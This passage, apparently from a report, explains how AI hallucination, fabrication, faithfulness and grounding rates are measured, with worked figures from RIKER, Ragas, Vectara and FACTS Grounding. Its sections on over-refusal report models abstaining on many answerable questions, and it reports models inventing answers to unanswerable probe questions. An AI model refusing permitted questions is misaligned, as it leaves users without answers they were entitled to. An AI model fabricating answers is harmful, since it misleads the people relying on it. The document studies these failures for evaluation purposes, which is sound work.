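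Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers under different instructions. One version told the judge to count any claim that the reference didn't support. Another told it to count only contradictions and specific false details, and added that a claim missing from the reference isn't necessarily wrong. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "Paris, on the Seine", the answer is a hallucination under the first version but not the second.

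The table gives the share of Mistral 7B's 300 answers that each judge labelled as hallucinations. The human annotator's figure was 51%.

| Judge | Told to count unsupported claims | Told to count contradictions and false details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 59% |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 45% |
| GPT-5-nano | 69% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58% | 13% |
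| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54% | 52% |

With GPT-5.4 as the judge, changing the instructions lowered the measured rate by 40 percentage points on the same answers. The rate hardly changed with Claude Opus 4.7, so a judge's general ability doesn't determine how it will interpret an instruction. Llama 3 8B overcorrected and missed 117 of the 153 answers the human had labelled as hallucinations.

Valjakka and colleagues also checked whether the second set of instructions worked better because it was longer and included a decision tree. Using GPT-5-mini, they tested a short version of the second set and a structured version of the first. Only the change in definition made a detectable difference. In another test, they removed the extra details from answers. Under the first set of instructions, the share of acceptable answers that judges wrongly labelled as hallucinations fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Most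 of the disagreement had come from true additions that the reference didn't mention.

The second set of instructions may still not be right for probe questions. Valjakka and colleagues were measuring whether answers are true, and they note that support from the source is often the right standard when a model works from documents. A judge told to look only for contradictions and false details might accept an invented rent of $1,950 for Pratt, because nothing in the documents shows it is false.

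A third set of instructions added a rule for this situation. If the reference is "Unknown" or similar, the judge should label any "confident specific claim" a hallucination. The rule would catch a flat "$1,950" but might miss "probably about $2,000", which isn't confident. Overall, the judge was no more accurate with these instructions than with the second set. But few of the study's questions resembled probes, so the result is weak evidence about how well the rule would work in a fabrication test.

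The researchers limited the models to 96 or 128 tokens, which cut some answers off. They labelled the text that was there, so a cut-off answer counted as a hallucination only if it had already made a false claim, such as giving a false date. The same approach would work for probe questions, as long as the tester also reported how many replies were incomplete.

A judge can produce an accurate overall rate while mislabelling many individual replies. Under the second set of instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 came within about one percentage point of the human rate for Mistral 7B. But it labelled 24 acceptable answers as hallucinations and missed 20 real ones, so 44 of its 300 labels were wrong. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, but they might not for a model that hallucinates much less often.

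Human labels are not perfect either. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271, or 90.3%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.81. The highest kappa for any judge was 0.78, for GPT-5.4 on Llama 3 8B's answers under the second set of instructions. Under the first set, the same judge scored 0.31 on those answers and 0.02 on Mistral 7B's.

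## How the rate is counted and how certain it is

Once every reply has a label, the fabrication rate is a simple fraction:

fabrication rate = invented answers to probe questions ÷ all replies to probe questions

The fabrication rate is the percentage of probe questions for which the model invents an answer, so replies to answerable questions don't affect it. If a tester asks 900 answerable questions and 100 probe questions, and the model invents answers to 5 of the probes, the fabrication rate is 5%, even though those 5 answers are only 0.5% of all its replies.

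The best result in Roig's second study was a fabrication rate of 1.19%, from GLM-4.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 32,000 tokens of documents. The paper's conclusion shortens this to "1.19% of answers", which is easy to misread because the denominator is only the probe questions. The published percentages suggest that about a third of the questions at that length were probes, so these fabrications came to about 0.4% of all the model's replies. In ordinary use, the share would depend on how often people ask about things their documents don't contain.

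### A hallucination rate with another denominator

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" that looks similar but measures something different, because it comes from a test of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The models get no documents or search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. Every question has a correct answer, so none is a probe. A grading model labels each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

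Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the version released in October 2026, defines the rate as:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator is the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, so it shrinks as the model gets more questions right. Suppose two models each give 10 wrong answers to 100 questions. If the first answers 80 correctly and abstains on 10, its hallucination rate is 50%, while if the second answers 20 correctly and abstains on 70, its rate is 12.5%. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions.

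The lowest rate on the current page is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This cannot be meaningfully compared with GLM-4.5's 1.19%, because the 4% concerns gaps in a model's memory and the 1.19% concerns gaps in a set of documents. Even results from the two versions of the test are not comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy.

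The two formulas would give the same result on probe questions alone. No reply to a probe can be correct or partially correct, so the denominator would be all the replies.

### How much eleven probe questions can show

In his first study, Roig asked 110 questions at 32,000 tokens, and about 11 of them were probes. He asked each probe eight times, which gave about 88 replies to probes per model. GLM-4.5 abstained every time, for a fabrication rate of 0.0%, which Roig describes as "perfect hallucination resistance".

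A model that sometimes invents answers could still invent none in 88 replies. Its true rate is the rate it would have over all the questions of this kind that a tester could generate. If that rate were 2% and the replies were independent, the chance of seeing no inventions in 88 replies would be 0.98^88, or about 17%.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives the highest true rate that is reasonably compatible with a score of zero. If a tester sees no inventions in *n* independent replies, the upper 95% bound is about 3 ÷ *n*. For 88 replies, that is 3.4%. But if the model always responds to a given question in the same way, asking it eight times adds no information, and the test has only 11 independent results. The shortcut is less accurate for such small numbers, and an exact calculation gives an upper bound of about 24%.

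The usual formula for a margin of error doesn't work when the measured rate is zero. It takes the square root of *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*, where *p* is the measured rate and *n* is the number of questions, so the margin is also zero, however few questions the tester asked. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against formulas of this kind for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

The second study had more probes. Most of its percentages at 32,000 tokens are consistent with 126 probe questions asked eight times each, so a rate of 1.19% would be 12 fabricated answers in 1,008 replies. If the replies were independent, the 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible true rates, would run from about 0.7% to 2.1%. Roig planned the eight runs partly so that he could calculate such intervals, but the paper's results tables don't include them.

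### Why asking the same question again adds less

Replies to the same question tend to be similar. If Owen Pratt's name resembles a real tenant's, a model may invent his rent in most of the eight runs, but never for a tenant with a more distinctive name. Statisticians call such groups of related results clusters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends averaging the results for each question first, then calculating the uncertainty from those averages.

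Miller separates the uncertainty into two parts. One comes from the choice of questions, and the other from the model's varying replies to the same question:

variance of the rate = (variance between questions + variance within a question ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*

Here, *n* is the number of different questions and *K* is the number of times the tester asks each one. A larger *K* reduces only the second part. In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. By his formula, asking each question eight times instead of once would cut the variance by 58%, and repeating them more could never cut it by more than 67%. Asking eight times as many different questions once each would cut it by 87.5%.

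Survey researchers use a related formula called the design effect, 1 + ρ(*K* − 1), where ρ measures how alike the replies to one question are, from 0 (no more alike than chance) to 1 (identical). *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, applies it to repeated answers. Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives the number of independent replies that would be equally informative. If ρ were one-third, as in Miller's example, the first study's 88 replies would be as informative as about 26 independent ones.

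The table applies three values of ρ to GLM-4.5's results.

| How alike the eight replies are | Design effect | First study: 0 of 88 invented | Second study: 12 of 1,008 invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than chance (ρ = 0) | 1 | Up to 3.4% | 0.7% to 2.1% |
| Partly alike (ρ = 1/3) | 3.3 | Up to 11% | 0.4% to 3.2% |
| Identical (ρ = 1) | 8 | Up to 24% | 0.3% to 5.0% |

The last row is an outer limit for the second study because twelve is not a multiple of eight, so the model must have invented an answer to at least one question in some runs but not in others. A tester with the individual replies wouldn't have to guess ρ. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing test results, estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole clusters at random, keeping all eight replies to a question together.

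Questions about the same text can also form a cluster. Miller calculated margins of error for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and found that accounting for the shared passages roughly tripled the margins. In RIKER, several L12 questions might concern the same lease, and all questions at one context length share a single collection of documents.

### The same models on different questions

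Alibaba's Qwen3-Next had a fabrication rate of 40.9% at 32,000 tokens in the first study and 7.04% in the second. Other models also ranked differently in the two studies. The table compares three measurements for seven models. One of these measurements comes from 600 probe questions that Roig added to the first study for ten of its models.

| Model | First study, about 11 probes | First study, 600 probes | Second study, 126 probes, lowest rate |
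|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.19% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6.8% | 18.4% | 12.20% |
| GLM-4.6 | 10.2% | 9.7% | 7.04% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 6.35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.1% | 15.5% | 19.84% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.8% | 38.8% | 49.50% |
| Qwen3-Next | 40.9% | 19.9% | 7.04% |

Qwen3-Coder-480B does much better than Qwen3-Next in the first column. The two are almost equal in the second, and Qwen3-Next does better in the third.

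Roig attributes the 40.9% to the smallest test having too few probe questions. The 600-probe result makes this plausible. If a model's true rate were 20% and its eight replies to each question always matched, it would still invent answers to four or more of 11 questions about one time in six.

The further drop from 19.9% to 7.04% is harder to attribute to chance, because both tests had more than 100 probes. The second study used new documents and questions, possibly with a different mix of absent names and absent clauses. Each of its figures is also the lowest from several settings, whereas the first study used only one setting. Software may also have contributed. In the second study, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a rate of 14.38% on AMD servers at three settings, but only 6.35% to 8.43% on Nvidia servers. Roig suspects that the cause was a different version of the program that ran the model, not the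 chips.

Roig checked the stability of the results in two ways. First, he generated three more collections of documents at 128,000 tokens and tested four models on them. Overall accuracy varied by 1.5 percentage points for the two best models and by 6.1 points for the weakest, and the broad ranking stayed the same. He did not report separate figures for fabrication in this check, and fabrication makes up only about a tenth of the overall score.

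For the second, more relevant check, Roig divided the 600 probe questions into four sets of 150, all about the same documents. Across the ten models, the spread in fabrication rates between sets ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Granite-4-Small, a weak IBM model that invented answers to about 54% of probes, to 7.3 points for Qwen3-235B. A small spread in points can still be a large relative change for a model that rarely fabricates. GLM-4.5's rate more than doubled between its lowest and highest sets, from 1.2% to 2.7%.

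Qwen3-235B's rates were 11.2%, 18.5%, 16.2% and 16.0%, a span of 7.3 points. If each set had 1,200 independent replies, four such rates would typically span only about 2 points. With 150 independent results per set, they would span about 6, much closer to the actual span. For this model at least, the choice of questions seems to have affected the rate far more than variation between runs did.

The first paper gives conflicting information about the length of the documents in this check. Its summary of the experiments lists the four sets at 32,000 tokens, but the text describes the documents as the 128,000-token collection. The token counts suggest the shorter length is correct. Ten models processed 2.64 billion input tokens over 96,000 replies, or about 27,500 tokens per reply. That is almost the same as the average in the main test at 32,000 tokens, and far below the average of about 98,000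 in the main test at 128,000 tokens.

### The effect of choosing each model's lowest rate

In the second study, Roig tested models at four temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word) and ran many of them on more than one kind of hardware. The 1.19% for GLM-4.5 is its lowest rate at any combination of temperature and hardware. Its rate was 1.88% at the combination with the best overall accuracy.

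Part of such a difference may be real, because temperature can affect how a model answers. But the lowest of several measured rates also tends to be low partly by chance. Suppose a model's true rate is 2% at every setting and a tester collects 1,008 independent replies at each. By chance alone, the lowest of four measured rates will average roughly 1.5%, and the lowest of eight roughly 1.4%. This bias would be smaller if the model's replies varied less from run to run.

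Fabrication rates can differ considerably between runs of the same model. Roig ran Qwen3-235B at a temperature of zero on two servers with the same Nvidia hardware and got rates of 24.01% and 21.63%. The gap is 24 replies, equal to the replies to three questions across all eight runs. Reporting only the lower rate would make the model look better without justification.

Roig labels the lowest rates as best cases and warns that users should expect higher ones, since they are unlikely to know which temperature suits their model. His warning does not cover luck, which is another reason to expect a higher rate. A tester can remove the effect of luck by choosing the best setting on one set of questions and measuring the rate on another, which would be easy with RIKER's generated questions. The same applies to naming the best of 35 models, because luck probably helped lower the winner's rate too.

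### Why the rate needs an over-refusal rate beside it

A model that always abstains has a fabrication rate of zero, so a tester should also report the over-refusal rate, which is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains.

Less extreme versions of this problem occur in real models. In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had a hallucination rate of 0% when instructed to abstain if they lacked evidence, but they also abstained on 10% of the answerable questions. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a more extreme case from the HalluLens tests, in which Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate on one set of factual questions, counting only those it attempted, but refused 56.77% of the questions that had answers.

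A higher abstention rate isn't always bad. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models about real people, places and works without supplying documents. A program compared each reply with a description of the subject and labelled it aligned, hallucinated or abstained. "Aligned" means the reply was broadly about the right thing, even if some details were wrong. Two small models had the same share of aligned replies but very different hallucination rates, because the one that hallucinated less abstained more often.

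| Share of replies | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 38.80% | 38.80% |
| Hallucinated | 30.00% | 58.67% |
| Abstained | 31.20% | 2.53% |
| Hallucinated, leaving out abstentions | 43.64% | 60.21% |

Llama's extra abstentions seem to have replaced hallucinations rather than good answers, so most users would be better off with Llama. The hallucination rate alone would not show this, because a model could also reach 30% by refusing questions it would have answered well. Leaving abstentions out of the denominator, as in the last row, shrinks the gap between the models from about 29 percentage points to 17, although the replies are the same.

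Some testers combine the two kinds of error into one score. Jackson and colleagues subtract the share of wrong answers from the share of correct ones and count abstentions as zero. They note that a model refusing every question would have ranked fourth of the 36 they tested, because most models gave more wrong answers than correct ones. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall index of model ability. It gives accuracy twice as much weight, so a model that refused every question would score zero on the more heavily weighted measure.

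What counts as over-refusal also depends on which sources a model is supposed to use. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models given only irrelevant search results often refused questions they could have answered correctly from memory, and it treats these refusals as over-refusal. For a company that wants answers only from its own files, the same refusals would be correct, and the questions would be probes.

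Roig doesn't report an over-refusal rate, but his grounding accuracy sets an upper limit on it, because an abstention on an answerable question counts as an error. At the setting where GLM-4.5 had a fabrication rate of 1.88%, it answered 97.72% of single-document questions correctly, so it can't have abstained on more than 2.28% of them. For GLM-4.5 Air, a smaller version with a fabrication rate of 5.75%, the limit is 8.93%. Each model's actual rate could be anywhere from zero to its limit, depending on how many of its errors were abstentions.

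## How faithfulness scores work, and what they miss

To score claim-based faithfulness, a judge reads each reply alongside the documents and checks how much of the reply they support. Unlike measuring a fabrication rate, this doesn't require probe questions or a record of what the documents leave out, so a company can score replies to whatever its staff ask. A widely used version is part of Ragas, an open-source toolkit for testing retrieval systems, which Es, James and colleagues introduced in *Ragas* (2023).

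### Scoring a reply one statement at a time

Es and colleagues call an answer faithful if a reader could infer its claims from the supplied text. An LLM judge first splits the reply into short statements. It then compares each statement with the text and gives a verdict of yes or no. The score is:

claim-based faithfulness = supported statements ÷ all statements in the reply

Suppose a user asks for a summary of Ruth Calder's lease, and the model replies, "Ruth Calder rents a flat for $2,400 a month on a two-year lease, and she paid a $300 pet deposit." The judge might split this into four statements: she rents a flat, the rent is $2,400 a month, the lease runs for two years, and she paid a $300 pet deposit. The lease supports the first three but has no pet clause, so the score is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75.

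The score depends on how the judge splits the reply into statements. If it merged the flat and the rent into one statement, the score would be 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. The score also depends on the reply's length. With the original split, six more correct details would raise it to 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9, even though the reply would still contain the invented deposit.

The score also does not distinguish misreading a text from inventing a fact. In an example from the Ragas toolkit's documentation page for the score, *Faithfulness*, a text gives Einstein's birthday as 14 March and a reply gives it as 20 March. The reply also correctly states that Einstein was born in Germany, so it scores 0.5. If the text had given no birthday and the reply had invented one, the score would be the same.

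Es and colleagues checked the score on 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022. For each page, ChatGPT wrote a question that the introduction answered in full, then answered it twice, once with the introduction and once without. Two people picked the more faithful answer in each pair, and Ragas gave that answer the higher score 95% of the time. When ChatGPT was asked to rate each answer from 0 to 10, its ratings matched people's choices 72% of the time.

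It is fairly easy to tell an answer based on a text from one written without it, and every question in the test was answerable, so the test shows little about replies to probe questions. Roig cites a less favourable check by another company, in which the correlations between Ragas' metrics and human ratings had a harmonic mean (a kind of average) of 0.55. That isn't directly comparable with the 95%, which is a share of correct choices.

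### When the reply is "The documents don't say"

Ragas may give a correct abstention no score. If the judge finds no statements to check in "The documents don't say", the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0 and Ragas returns "NaN" (not a number).

aldrinjenson described the problem in *Getting nan(not a number) when evaluating faithfulness* (2024), a bug report on the software site GitHub, after asking questions that the retrieved passages didn't cover. A Ragas developer replied that the blank was deliberate, because such an answer isn't unfaithful and so shouldn't get a score. The judge's instructions, which another user posted in the thread, include an example in which an apology for not answering becomes an empty list of statements.

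Ragas also returns a blank (NaN) when it can't parse the judge's output, according to its FAQ. Several people in the GitHub thread got blanks for ordinary answers, mostly with weaker judge models, so a tester can't assume that every blank is an abstention.

Leaving abstentions unscored is reasonable for a single reply, but it can make an average useless. Suppose two models each answer 100 probe questions. The first abstains on 90 and invents 10 answers, while the second abstains on 10 and invents 90. If every invented answer scores zero and abstentions are excluded, both models have an average faithfulness of zero, even though their fabrication rates are 10% and 90%.

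Some abstentions will get a score. A judge could treat "There is no lease for Owen Pratt" as a factual statement and have to decide whether 369 documents support it. The reply would score 1 if the judge said yes and 0 if it said no, so the same correct abstention could get a 1, a 0 or a blank.

Langfuse, which makes monitoring software for language models, recommends in *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge* telling the judge that a model's statement that it cannot answer is not a claim, because the judge will otherwise penalize the honest behaviour a company wants. The judge then treats abstentions more consistently, but the tester still has to count them separately.

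### Tools that look only for contradictions

DeepEval, another testing toolkit, also has a score called faithfulness, but it penalizes only claims that contradict the supplied text. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports scores between 0.893 and 0.902 for systems given retrieved passages. The score rose to 0.978 when the researchers supplied no passages, because there was nothing to contradict.

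The table applies the two definitions to three short replies. The documents give Calder's rent as $2,400 and don't mention Pratt.

| Reply | Ragas: share of statements supported | DeepEval: share of statements not contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| "Ruth Calder pays $2,400 a month." | 1 | 1 |
| "Ruth Calder pays $2,700 a month." | 0 | 0 |
| "Owen Pratt pays $1,950 a month." | 0 | 1 |

A score of this kind can catch misreadings but is nearly blind to the errors that probe questions are meant to reveal.

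The biomedical study calls its 0.978 a measurement artifact and advises reading faithfulness alongside answer relevancy, which measures how directly a reply addresses the question. Reading the two together would expose a faithful reply that is off the subject, but not necessarily Pratt's invented rent, which answers the question directly. Es and colleagues deliberately leave factual accuracy out of their version of the relevance score.

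The study also says its prompt suppressed hallucination by telling the model to use only the retrieved passages. The high scores are weak evidence for this, because the model could have added many unsupported details without contradicting anything.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Some testers use a specialized classifier instead of a general-purpose LLM judge. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, makes one called HHEM, and Ragas can use a free version of it to check statements. Since 2023, Vectara has used HHEM to run a public leaderboard of how often models hallucinate when summarizing articles.

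Each model receives the same articles, with instructions to use only the information in the text. HHEM then gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination:

hallucination rate = summaries scoring below 0.5 ÷ articles the model summarized

HHEM gives one verdict on the whole summary, so this is strictly a support score, although Vectara's researchers also describe their work as measuring faithfulness. Scoring whole summaries instead of individual claims has a large effect on the numbers. Suppose a model writes 20-statement summaries, and each statement has a 0.5% chance of being unsupported. Its average claim-based faithfulness would be 99.5%, but about 9.5% of its summaries would count as hallucinations if the errors were independent and the detector caught them all. A model that wrote longer summaries would have a higher hallucination rate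 even if it made no more errors per statement. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries, which helps readers allow for this.

A model may also decline to summarize an article. Vectara excludes refusals from the hallucination rate and reports the share of articles summarized as a separate "answer rate", since a model could otherwise improve its position by refusing difficult articles. When the current version of the leaderboard launched, its main chart included only models with an answer rate of at least 95%.

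That version dates from late 2025. The original leaderboard used 1,000 articles, and it no longer separated models well because so many had reached low rates. The new version uses more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. About half are complex texts, such as a reference manual for an electronic device.

Rates rose with the harder material. At launch, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%, while the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Vectara has since added newer models, so these figures describe the models of late 2025. They still show that a model's general ability is a poor predictor of its rank on this leaderboard.

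Vectara doesn't publish the articles, which helps keep them out of training data but prevents outsiders from repeating the test. *hallucination leaderboard*, DEV.co's summary of the project, points out that the free version of HHEM may also perform differently from the commercial version used for the published rates.

### How well the detectors work

A faithfulness score can only be as accurate as the judge or classifier that checks the text. FaithBench (Bao et al., 2024) is a set of deliberately hard cases from models on Vectara's original leaderboard. Even the best detectors had an accuracy near 50% on it, so they were unreliable on close cases.

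Part of the same team then developed FaithJudge, an LLM judge described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025). Before grading a response, FaithJudge receives examples of hallucinations that people have marked in other models' responses to the same source, which illustrate the mistakes models tend to make with that text. Tamber and colleagues report that this substantially improves automatic evaluation. However, people must first label responses to every source. The method therefore works well for comparing new models on a fixed set of articles, but not for checking replies about a company's latest contracts.

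FaithJudge has its own leaderboard, which covers question answering and descriptions of structured data as well as summaries. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates ranging from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5 72B.

*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) found that LLM judges usually correlate better with human judgement than other automatic methods do. This comparison doesn't show that any of the methods is accurate enough to measure a low error rate.

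Results from March 2026 suggest that detectors are improving but still miss hallucinated answers. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a page that collects published test results, lists scores for five detectors on a set of labelled answers. Vectara's detector was right every time it flagged an answer, but it found only 26.9% of the hallucinated ones. A newer method, RT4CHART, found 71.8%, and 84.5% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated.

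These errors can distort a published rate. If 40% of a model's answers contained hallucinations, a detector with the first set of results would report a rate of about 11%, and one with the second would report about 34%. These figures can't be used to correct Vectara's leaderboard, because detectors perform differently on different texts. But they show that a hallucination rate may be low partly because the detector missed some hallucinations.

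### When the source always has enough to go on

Most faithfulness tests give the model a source that contains what it needs. An article always has something to summarize, and Es and colleagues' questions all had answers in the text. A model in such a test may never be asked about someone the source doesn't mention, like Owen Pratt, so even a perfect detector would reveal little about how often it invents answers to such questions.

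Two models appear in both the FaithJudge results and Roig's second study, and their order is reversed.

| Model | Hallucination rate, FaithJudge | Fabrication rate, RIKER at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.44% | 41.67% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.74% | 21.43% |

Llama scores slightly better on mistakes in ordinary responses, but it invents answers to probe questions about twice as often. The contrast is larger for IBM's Granite 4 models. Vectara named Granite 4 among the models with rates not far above the leader's 3.3%. Roig tested three Granite 4 models at 32,000 tokens, and their lowest fabrication rates were 43%, 53% and 78%.

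The missing probe questions may not explain all of this. The two tests may have used different versions of Granite 4, and most of Vectara's articles are probably easier to handle than a prompt with more than a hundred business documents. The Granite models also did poorly on RIKER's answerable questions. Still, a company that chose one of them for its low hallucination rate in summaries could get fabricated answers when its staff asked about something missing from the files.

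The gap comes from the choice of questions, not from Ragas' formula. A tester could ask probe questions and use Ragas to score the replies. A reply of just "$1,950 a month" would score zero, and most abstentions would get a blank score, so the share of zeros would be close to the fabrication rate if the tester kept the blanks in the denominator. The match would be worse for long replies, because a reply with one invented rent and nine supported statements would score 0.9.

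Faithfulness scores can also catch invented details in longer answers that a fabrication rate can miss. RIKER's questions require a short final answer, often a single number, which leaves a model little room to add anything. But people often ask for summaries, comparisons and explanations. A model could correctly report that Owen Pratt has no lease, then add a nonexistent pet deposit to a summary of Ruth Calder's lease. The probe question about Pratt wouldn't reveal the second error, but checking each statement in the summary could.

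Roig acknowledges that single answers give a limited picture. The first RIKER paper suggests that future tests ask for a list of documents and specific details from each one. Such a test would give a model more chances to invent something while keeping a complete record of the correct answers.

### How RIKER combines reading and abstaining

Combined faithfulness, the score that Roig calls simply "faithfulness", pools answerable single-document questions with probe questions. Unlike most faithfulness scores, it includes a test of invention, but the result depends on how many questions of each kind are in the pool:

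combined faithfulness = *w* × grounding accuracy + (1 − *w*) × (1 − fabrication rate)

Here, *w* is the share of the pooled questions that are answerable. In Roig's first study, about 50% of questions were about single documents, 10% were probes, and the rest required several documents. The ratio of single-document questions to probes was five to one, so *w* was about 0.83. Roig doesn't give the ratio for the second study, but the published scores fit equal numbers of the two, which would make *w* 0.5.

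Changing the weights changes Llama 3.1 70B's combined faithfulness score by about 14 points, even though the model's replies are the same. In the second study, the model had a grounding accuracy of 89.95% and a fabrication rate of 53.04%, so it handled 46.96% of probe questions correctly. Equal weights give a combined score of (89.95 + 46.96) ÷ 2, or about 68.5%, which matches the published figure. The first study's weights would give (5 × 89.95 + 46.96) ÷ 6, or about 82.8%.

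A reader comparing the two papers could therefore wrongly conclude that Llama 3.1 70B had become less reliable. Its published score fell from 75.0% in the first study to 68.5% in the second, but with the first study's weights it would have risen to 82.8%. The model read better on the second set of questions but also invented answers more often, and the weights determine which change affects the score more.

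A single score can also hide differences between models in the same study. In the first study, Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-Coder-480B both had a combined faithfulness of 86.0% at 32,000 tokens. Qwen3-Next had a higher grounding accuracy (91.4% against 84.5%) but also a higher fabrication rate (40.9% against 6.8%). If the score had given equal weight to grounding accuracy and avoiding fabrication, Qwen3-Next would have scored about 75% and Qwen3-Coder about 89%. The fabrication rates are uncertain, but the arithmetic would be the same if they were exact.

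Roig suggests using the gap between combined faithfulness and grounding accuracy to gauge the effect of fabrication, but this gap also depends on the weights. For Llama 3.1 70B's results in the second study, it is about 21 percentage points with equal weights and 7 with the first study's weights. DeepSeek-V3, one of Roig's own examples, invented answers to 30.4% of probe questions at 128,000 tokens in the first study, yet its combined faithfulness was only 3 points below its grounding accuracy.

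The weights also determine how well a model would score by never answering. Its combined faithfulness would be about 17% in the first study and 50% in the second, where it would have beaten three of the 35 models at 32,000 tokens. Roig says the score matches a common business meaning of hallucination, a confidently wrong answer when the right information was available. But the score also penalizes over-refusals, which aren't confidently wrong.

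No single ratio is right for everyone. A company could estimate how often its staff ask about things missing from the files and weight the two rates accordingly. The result would be the share of single-document and unanswerable questions that the model is likely to handle correctly. If one such question in 20 had no answer, Llama 3.1 70B's second-study results would give a combined faithfulness of about 87.8%. That may be a fair estimate of its overall performance, but nobody could tell from it that the model invents an answer to more than half of the questions it should decline.

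## How grounding scores work, and what they miss

Two different measures are called "grounding". Grounding accuracy counts correct answers, so a tester needs an answer key and can ignore the rest of the reply. Support scores measure whether the documents back up the whole response, which a judge can assess without an answer key by comparing the full reply with the documents.

### Questions that one document can answer

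Roig calculates grounding accuracy from four types of question:

- L01, direct: the document states the fact. An example is "What is the monthly rent in Ruth Calder's lease?"
- L02, indirect: the model has to work the answer out. "How long is Calder's lease?" is an L02 question if the lease gives only the start and end dates.
- L03, conditional: the answer is in an optional section, as with "What is the pet deposit?" for a lease that has a pet clause.
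- L04, complex: the model has to combine conditions or parts of the same document. Roig gives no example, but one could be "What would Calder owe for leaving early?", if one clause sets the charge at two months' rent and another gives the rent.

The score is a simple share:

grounding accuracy = correct answers to L01–L04 questions ÷ all replies to L01–L04 questions

In the first study, GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 tied for the best grounding accuracy at 32,000 tokens, with 93.6%, or about 28 errors in 440 replies.

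Types L05 to L10 draw on several documents. They ask a model to count a landlord's leases (L05), add up or average rents (L06), compare two landlords (L07), list a landlord's tenants (L08), find a landlord's most recent lease end date (L09), or count the leases active in a given quarter (L10). Roig leaves these questions out of grounding accuracy because an error can have several causes. A model that counts eight leases instead of nine may have missed one, lost count or confused two landlords.

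The two groups of questions seem to test different skills. With 128,000 tokens of documents, GLM-4.5 answered 94.8% of single-document questions correctly but 68.5% of multi-document questions. With 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-235B did better on the multi-document questions, answering 95.5% correctly, compared with 85.2% of the single-document ones.

Leaving out L05 to L10 also means that grounding accuracy and the fabrication rate don't reflect some fabrications. If a model adds a made-up tenant to an L08 list, the scoring program marks the list wrong, but neither measure changes.

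### Support scores and FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Google test that produces a support score for long responses. People wrote its 1,719 requests, each about a document from the web, such as a medical study or an analysis of court rulings. Every prompt includes an instruction to use only that document. The documents average 2,500 tokens and none exceeds 32,000, so most are much shorter than RIKER's collections. The requests don't require expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning.

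In one of two checks on each response, each LLM judge decides whether the document supports every claim that needs support. A single unsupported claim fails the whole response. The instructions for two of the original three judges exempt opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers.

With only this check, a model could score well by being vague. Asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it could reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", which is true but useless. The judges therefore also decide whether the response adequately addresses the request. In the original version, a response failed this check only if all three judges rejected it, and it then counted as a failure even if the document supported every word. For each judge, the score is:

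support score = responses that pass both checks ÷ all responses

The published figure is the average across the judges. Jacovi and colleagues used judges from three different companies (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) because models tend to favour their own writing. In this test, the judges rated their own responses about 3% higher on average.

The check for evasive answers lowered the nine tested models' scores by 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points, enough to move Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. It probably missed many evasive answers. On 450 responses with known labels, the judges were right 67% to 70% of the time. The published error rates imply that two-thirds of those responses had the same label, so a judge that always gave that label would have been right 67% of the time.

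### The December 2025 results

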